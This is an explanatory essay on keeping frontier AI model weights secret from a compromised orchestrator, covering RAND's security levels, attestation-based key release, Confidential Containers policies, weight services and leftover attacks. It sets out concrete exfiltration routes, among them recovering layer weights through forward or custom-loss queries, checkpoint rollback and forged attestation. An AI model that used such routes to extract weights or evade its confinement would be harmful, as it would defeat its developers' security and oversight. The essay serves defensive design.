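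The usual proposal is to apply the strict rules only to machines that hold valuable weights. Thiergart and colleagues let researchers and AI systems try out unreviewed code elsewhere on the protected network. Experiments written by a model run there in confined environments with few privileges, and only tested and signed code enters the enclave that holds the weights. A researcher could develop a method on a small or public model, fix most of the mistakes there, and submit the finished program to run on the large one.

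This works well for research that carries over from small models to large ones. It is less useful to people who fine-tune the best model or study its internals, because they need its weights every day and would spend most of their time in the strict tier. Some of what they want to study may appear only in the largest models. The standard is a first draft with no results from a working laboratory, so the burden on these researchers is still unknown.

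A laboratory can reduce the burden of review by approving programs instead of individual runs. Reviewers could check a fine-tuning program once, then let researchers change its learning rate, batch size and choice of approved dataset without asking again. Most of the 200 daily runs might then need no new review. The permitted settings must not include a command, a package name or an arbitrary file path, because any of these could let researchers run unreviewed code again.

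## Can an orchestrator run work on weights it cannot read?

An orchestrator can start a job on weights it can't read if the hardware hides the job's memory from the software that launched it. This already works for answering queries with a finished model. Training is much harder, and most public designs leave it out.

Even with narrow permissions and reviewed code, an ordinary orchestrator can start a program on a machine that holds the plaintext weights. A stronger aim is to remove the orchestrator from the trusted computing base, which is the hardware and software that must behave correctly for the weights to stay secret. A hostile orchestrator could then ruin a job but not read the weights.

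### What RAND asks for

The usual yardstick is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), in which RAND, an American research institute, drew on interviews with 31 experts to define five security levels. Each level describes the attackers that a laboratory should be able to stop. The top three restrict how programs may use the weights:

| Level | Attackers | Access to the weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL3 | Insiders and capable groups outside government | Only through interfaces that make copying difficult |
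| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state attackers | Confidential computing where available, and hardware limits on output |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, or devices that hold the weights and can't output them |

At SL3, even an authorized researcher may not read the weights directly. Researchers can call functions that the security team has reviewed, run any code on a machine with tightly limited output, or work on an isolated network. RAND's example output limits are inconsistent. RAND suggests a total of less than 1% of the weights' size per year, but also a quota of 1 GB a month for each of up to 50 accounts. For a 1 TB model, the 1% limit is 10 GB a year, but the quotas would let one account send out 12 GB and 50 accounts send out 600 GB.

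Confidential computing, which SL4 requires, means running a program in a protected environment that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine. It was one of two measures that RAND's experts overwhelmingly supported. RAND requires that the environment resist physical attacks, never release the key to the weights, and run only audited, signed code that outputs nothing except the model's answers.

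For SL5, RAND proposes a device modeled on the hardware security module, which uses a secret key on request but never reveals it. The proposed device would run a model on request without revealing its weights. In 2024, RAND knew of no such device and did not think SL5 was achievable at the time.

Thiergart and colleagues developed SL5 further in their 2026 draft standard, which they hope will let laboratories reach that level by 2028 or 2029. They want each accelerator to be protected from the machine it sits in. Data would arrive encrypted, and the accelerator would decrypt it internally and encrypt the results before the host could fetch them. An attacker with full control of the host, including the orchestrator's daemon, would see only encrypted data. Current chips fall short of this, as NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators still rely on a protected environment on the main processor for memory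 isolation and code checks.

### Releasing the key only to approved software

The open-source project Confidential Containers runs each Kubernetes pod in its own confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor encrypts. Red Hat's *Introduction to attestation* explains that the project treats everything outside that machine, including the Kubernetes control plane, as a possible attacker.

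The weights stay encrypted until the virtual machine proves what it is running. It does this through attestation, which is signed evidence from the hardware of which software a machine has started. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide that Anthropic wrote with an AI security company, describes how a key service can use this evidence. With Confidential Containers, the sequence is roughly this:

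1. The model's owner encrypts the weights, puts them in ordinary storage and gives the key to a key service that the orchestrator doesn't control.
2. Kubernetes picks a machine, and the host starts a confidential virtual machine there.
3. The hardware records hashes (short fingerprints) of the software that starts, along with a hash of the rules the pod must follow.
4. The virtual machine creates a temporary pair of keys, one public and one private. It sends the key service an attestation document containing the hashes and the public key.
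5. The key service checks the hardware's signature and compares the hashes with its approved list. If they match, it encrypts the weights' key with the temporary public key and sends it back.
6. The virtual machine downloads the encrypted weights, decrypts them in its protected memory and passes them to the accelerator.

The orchestrator can carry all these messages without being able to read the key. If it starts different software, the hashes change and the key service does not release the key. If it resends a copied attestation document, the reply is still encrypted, and only the original virtual machine has the private key to decrypt it.

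### Which orders the virtual machine accepts

Kubernetes normally lets an administrator run a command inside any container, which would expose the weights. In Confidential Containers, the host sends requests to the Kata agent, a small program inside the virtual machine. *Confidential Containers Self-assessment* (Ylinen and Feldman-Fizthum, 2024) identifies this connection as the main place where untrusted software can send requests into the protected environment. The agent therefore checks each request against a policy.

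Edgeless Systems' *Policies* gives the exact rules for Contrast, a product that uses the same agent. The owner's software reads the description of the pod and generates a policy that:

- accepts only the exact container image that the owner specified;
- fixes the command and its arguments;
- rejects unexpected environment variables;
- forbids the host from starting more processes in the container;
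- forbids the host from sending data to the container's standard input, where a program would receive typed commands.

The policy reaches the virtual machine through Kubernetes, so a hostile control plane could replace it. The hash in step 3 keeps a replacement from working, because a weaker policy would have a different hash. Software in the virtual machine checks that the policy matches the hash, and the attestation document carries the same hash to the service that decides whether to trust the machine.

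Edgeless Systems also lists gaps in these checks. The Kubernetes control plane can start containers in any order or leave some out. If one container runs the model and another filters its answers, Kubernetes could start the model without the filter. Kubernetes can also leave out environment variables the owner expected. In Ray versions before 2.61, an attacker who controlled Kubernetes could withhold the token and the login setting, start the cluster without a login, and then submit a job over the network.

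Contrast also doesn't check the contents of volumes other than the container's main one. If a training program loads a pickle file from such a volume, the control plane could replace the file with one that runs code next to the weights. The rule against extra processes wouldn't prevent this, because the approved program itself would load the file.

These checks must happen inside the virtual machine or at the key service, since an attacker who controls Kubernetes can skip its admission rules. CNCF's *Automating Confidential Containers (CoCo) infrastructure with Kyverno* (2026) makes this point about Kyverno, a program that applies such rules. Kyverno can make confidential pods easier to set up, but the owner still has to verify the image and the pod's description through attestation.

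Ray doesn't fit this design easily. A Ray worker runs whatever function the driver sends it, so a driver and head node outside the protected environment could send a function that returns the weights. The operator would have to put the whole Ray cluster in confidential virtual machines and restrict who can submit jobs. Ray would still be in the trusted computing base, though Kubernetes would not. NVIDIA, whose reference architecture runs Confidential Containers with its accelerators, likewise warns that the hardware doesn't protect against flaws in the application.

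### Who controls the key and the approved list?

Anyone who can change the key service's rules can read the model without attacking the protected machine. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places to put the service.

The easiest way to manage the decryption key is to use the cloud provider's own key service. But if an attacker takes over the model owner's administrator account on Amazon's cloud, they can find the encrypted weights in storage, edit the key's policy and decrypt the weights. The orchestrator could accidentally get the same power if it can assign cloud roles to new machines and one of those roles can edit key policies. It would then be back in the trusted computing base.

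The owner can instead run a key service on a separate machine. A stolen cloud account is then not enough to get the key, but the owner has to build the service securely and check attestation documents correctly, which is difficult. The last option is to run the key service inside the protected environment so that the key never leaves it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic read RAND's conditions for SL4 and SL5 as effectively requiring this option. Running the service there is awkward because some of these environments have no lasting storage, so the service must stay running to keep the key.

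Approving a bad image is as dangerous as losing control of the key. Attestation proves only which program started, so a flawed program can have a valid attestation. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe how an attacker could start an old image that has a known flaw but is still on the approved list because the owner forgot to remove it. The key service releases the key, and the attacker uses the flaw to take over the program. A hostile orchestrator is well placed to do this because its normal job is to choose what to start.

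An attacker could also insert malicious code while the owner builds the image. One defense is a reproducible build, in which several parties compile the same source code and check that they get identical files. This catches a compromised build machine, but not a mistake in the source code that everyone compiled. Large libraries such as PyTorch add to the code that reviewers have to trust.

### A small service that holds the weights

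A laboratory can also keep the weights in a small service that performs a short list of operations, such as answering a question. The orchestrator runs on other machines and can only send requests to the service. It cannot start programs on the service's machines, so it needs no rules about which programs to start there.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which answers requests that are too demanding for a phone or laptop, has many of the restrictions such a service needs. Apple presents it as a way to protect users' data from intruders and Apple's own staff, not to keep weights secret. But a machine that staff can't inspect for user data is also harder to search for model weights.

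Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* rules out any privileged interface that would let the company's engineers bypass the privacy protections while the system is running. Gruber (2024) quotes Apple's description of the details. The machines have no remote shell or interactive debugging, nobody can switch on developer mode, and the software lacks the tools that debugging requires. Code signing prevents anyone from adding such tools later. Engineers still get metrics and error logs through channels designed not to reveal user data, but they can't log in to investigate a fault that the logs don't explain.

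By June 2026, Apple had announced an extension of Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centers, using NVIDIA accelerators and Intel processors. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes further protections there: a separate process first parses the data from each request, the system frequently restarts shared software, and a separate confidential virtual machine holds the keys. These protections would also suit a weight service, where the code that reads requests is the only part still exposed to the outside and therefore the obvious target.

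A service like this needs a control plane to start its machines and install updates. The laboratory benefits from the separation only if it keeps that control plane small and separate from the one researchers use every day.

### One inference job

Suppose a company wants to serve a 140 GB model on one machine with eight accelerators. The table lists the messages the orchestrator can send in normal operation.

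| Stage | To a confidential virtual machine | To a weight service |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Start this pod on this machine | None, because the service is already running |
| Load the model | Pass messages to the key service, deliver the encrypted weights | None |
| Answer a question | Deliver the question, return the answer | Answer this question |
| Monitor | Send status and any logs the policy allows | Send the permitted metrics |
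| Finish | Stop or restart the pod | Stop sending questions |

With the confidential virtual machine, a hostile orchestrator can start the wrong image, but it won't get the key. It can deliver damaged weights, which the program should detect if the encryption includes an integrity check. It can also read any logs that leave the virtual machine, so the program must not print secrets.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe systems in which the service provider decrypts the user's question before passing it to the protected environment. An orchestrator on the provider's side might then read questions and answers even though it can't read the weights. To prevent this, the user's device has to encrypt the question so that only the protected environment can decrypt it.

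With the weight service, the orchestrator can send fewer kinds of messages, but one of them lets it ask the model anything and read the answer.

### One training job

Suppose the company wants to train the same model further. If it stores each weight and gradient in two bytes and each of the Adam optimizer's two averages in four, training 70 billion parameters takes 840 GB for these values alone. A machine with eight 80 GB accelerators has 640 GB, so the job needs at least two machines.

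| Stage | To confidential virtual machines | To a weight service |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Start these pods on these machines | Start an approved kind of training run |
| Load | Deliver the encrypted checkpoint and the training data | Use these training examples |
| Train | Carry encrypted traffic between the machines | Run the model forward on these inputs, run it backward with these gradients |
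| Save | Store this encrypted checkpoint | Save a checkpoint inside the service |
| Recover from a crash | Restart the pods and deliver a checkpoint | Resume from this checkpoint |
| Finish | Stop the pods | End the run |

Before the virtual machines share anything, each has to check that the others are running approved software. Contrast does this with a program called the Coordinator, which verifies each pod's attestation and gives the pod a certificate to prove its identity to the others. The orchestrator doesn't issue the certificates, so it can't add a machine of its own to the group.

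An orchestrator that cannot read the weights can still interfere with training in ways that matter less for inference. After a crash, it could deliver last week's checkpoint in place of yesterday's. The old file would still decrypt because the same job wrote it, so the job needs a trustworthy record of which checkpoint is the latest. The orchestrator could also change the training data unless the owner signs it or the job checks it in some other way. The model might then learn something its owner didn't intend, even though its weights would stay secret.

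### Why training is harder

The same inference program can serve many models and rarely change, so reviewers can check it thoroughly and leave it on the approved list for months. Training code changes constantly, and somebody has to approve the new hash each time. Approving a general-purpose image that accepts any script would avoid this work, but attestation, like an image signature, wouldn't cover the script.

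RAND's condition that the code output only the model's answers makes sense for inference, but a training job also has to save checkpoints, which contain the weights. Reviewers therefore have to confirm that the code encrypts every copy it writes out, with a key that only approved software can get.

The forward and backward passes that a weight service would offer for training can also leak the weights. RAND suggests a forward function that accepts a list of numbers and returns the results from the model's last layer. In a single linear layer, the output is *y* = *Wx*, where *W* is the table of weights and *x* is the input. If a researcher sends an input with a 1 in position *i* and zeros everywhere else, the output is column *i* of the table. The researcher could therefore recover all the weights of a layer with 8,192 inputs in 8,192 requests.

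A real model has many layers with nonlinear steps between them, so copying it takes more work. But RAND warns that even a function that returns only the loss, the number that training is meant to reduce, is unsafe if researchers can define the loss themselves. They could define it as the value of one weight, then repeat the request for every other weight. A safe service would have to offer a fixed set of loss functions, which would restrict the many researchers whose work includes inventing new ones.

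The links between accelerators are another problem. NVIDIA's reference architecture requires a job's accelerators on one machine to belong to a single virtual machine, and doesn't support direct transfers between devices over the machine's PCI bus. The design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic doesn't cover training or the security of links between accelerators. Thiergart and colleagues require accelerators to encrypt those links and to verify each other without relying on the host.

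They also keep each weight enclave in one building. Large transfers between enclaves have to travel on encrypted physical media, which could make it impossible to train one model across several sites. They speculate that reinforcement learning might work if the sites exchanged updates this way once a day, but list the question as open.

Apple's example is also less useful for training. Apple promises that Private Cloud Compute keeps nothing from a request after answering it. *PCC* (2024), a review of the announcement by the security company Trail of Bits, points out that this promise could hold for inference but probably not for training, because a model retains traces of its training data in its weights.

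A company might protect only inference and train in the ordinary way, but then the training cluster still has plaintext weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest either tightening security on those machines and destroying the unencrypted copy once the protected version is ready, or training in a protected environment too. If an unencrypted backup is left behind, an attacker who finds it can take the weights without defeating the hardware protections.

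### What a hostile orchestrator can still do

The orchestrator can always keep a job from running. Ylinen and Feldman-Fizthum note that the host controls whether and when a virtual machine runs. An attacker could stop a training run the day before a deadline or restart it every hour. The owner can keep spare capacity under a separate orchestrator, but this is expensive.

Encrypted traffic also leaks information. The size of a checkpoint roughly reveals the number of parameters. The orchestrator can see how many machines a run uses, how long it lasts and how often it saves. The timing of answers can reveal more, so RAND requires at SL5 that computing time not depend on the weights' values. A competitor might value this information, though it amounts to far less than the model itself.

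Permitted operations are harder to deal with because the service exists to perform them. An attacker who controls a weight service's main customer can use the model as freely as the customer could, or collect its answers to train an imitation. Limiting the number of queries slows both. RAND estimates that sending out the weights themselves at 100 tokens a second would take months. This seems very cautious, since at four bytes a token a 1 TB model would take 79 years. Training an imitation needs far less data, so it is the more realistic danger at that speed.

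A compromised host could also try running approved operations in a harmful order, which Thiergart and colleagues warn about. For example, one operation might copy a block of memory and another might prepare results for output, and both might be harmless in their usual order. The standard suggests that the accelerator's built-in software could check that operations run in an approved order, as in Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design. Alternatively, it suggests that the laboratory could combine many operations into a few larger programs and verify those, which takes more engineering but avoids waiting for chip makers.

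### Physical attacks on the hardware

These designs rely on the hardware's signature being genuine. In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack on the protected environments in recent Intel and AMD processors. They built a device for less than $1,000, placed it between the processor and its memory, and recorded the encrypted data passing through. The encryption always turns the same data at the same address into the same output. The researchers used these repetitions to recover secret keys, including those that Intel machines use for attestation. With the attestation keys, they could forge evidence that a machine was running protected software.

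Intel and AMD replied that these features are not meant to prevent attacks requiring physical access. NVIDIA takes a similar position in its reference architecture, advising operators to keep the machines in physically secure data centers. Their position leaves RAND's first condition for SL4 unmet. Thiergart and colleagues want future accelerators to detect tampering and, if necessary, erase their secrets.

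An attacker who has only broken into an orchestrator over the internet can't attach a device to the victim machine's memory, but could buy a server of the same type, extract its attestation key, and use the key to make a fake machine look genuine to the victim's key service. The key service can prevent this by verifying each machine's identity as well as its software, and accepting only machines that the owner has registered.

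Apple's system in Google's data centers has two safeguards. Apple keeps a permanent public-style ledger of the hardware in the fleet, and it can add entries but not alter old ones. It also requires attestation for the components that could leak user data, based on at least two sources of trust from independent vendors, so a forger would need to defeat both. Neither safeguard stops a data center employee from tampering with a registered machine, though the second should make the tampering harder to hide.

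### What is in use?

| Design | Status | Known scale |
|---|---|---|
| Private Cloud Compute on Apple's hardware | In use since 2024, for inference | Apple's worldwide service |
| Private Cloud Compute in Google's data centers | Announced by June 2026, with protections to be phased in over a summer preview | No figures |
| Confidential virtual machines | Available from Amazon, Google and Microsoft | No figures for large models |
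| Confidential Containers with NVIDIA accelerators | Supported reference architecture | Up to all the accelerators in one machine per virtual machine |
| Anthropic and Pattern Labs' inference design | Published design guide | No deployment reported in the guide |
| RAND's sealed device for weights | Proposal | None known to RAND in 2024 |
| SL5 data centers | Draft standard and prototypes | Mock data centers |

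Apple's service is the best evidence that a company can run inference for very many people without giving its engineers shell access to the machines. It is weaker evidence that weights can be kept secret, because Apple designed it to protect user data. The team behind the SL5 standard is building its mock data centers with frontier laboratories, according to MATS, an AI safety research program.

Laboratories that use several kinds of chip face a further obstacle. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, a survey elsiejang1 wrote after November 2025, reports that Google's TPU accelerators did not yet support confidential computing. Anthropic uses TPUs along with Amazon's and NVIDIA's chips. If it copies a model to all three, an attacker can target the one with the weakest protection.

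Another outside commentator, attacksurfaceai, estimates in *Closing the AI Security Gap* that frontier companies are at about SL3 overall, though individual systems could be better or worse. At SL3, RAND expects companies to restrict how their researchers use the weights, but not yet to hide the weights from the machines and orchestrators that run the work.
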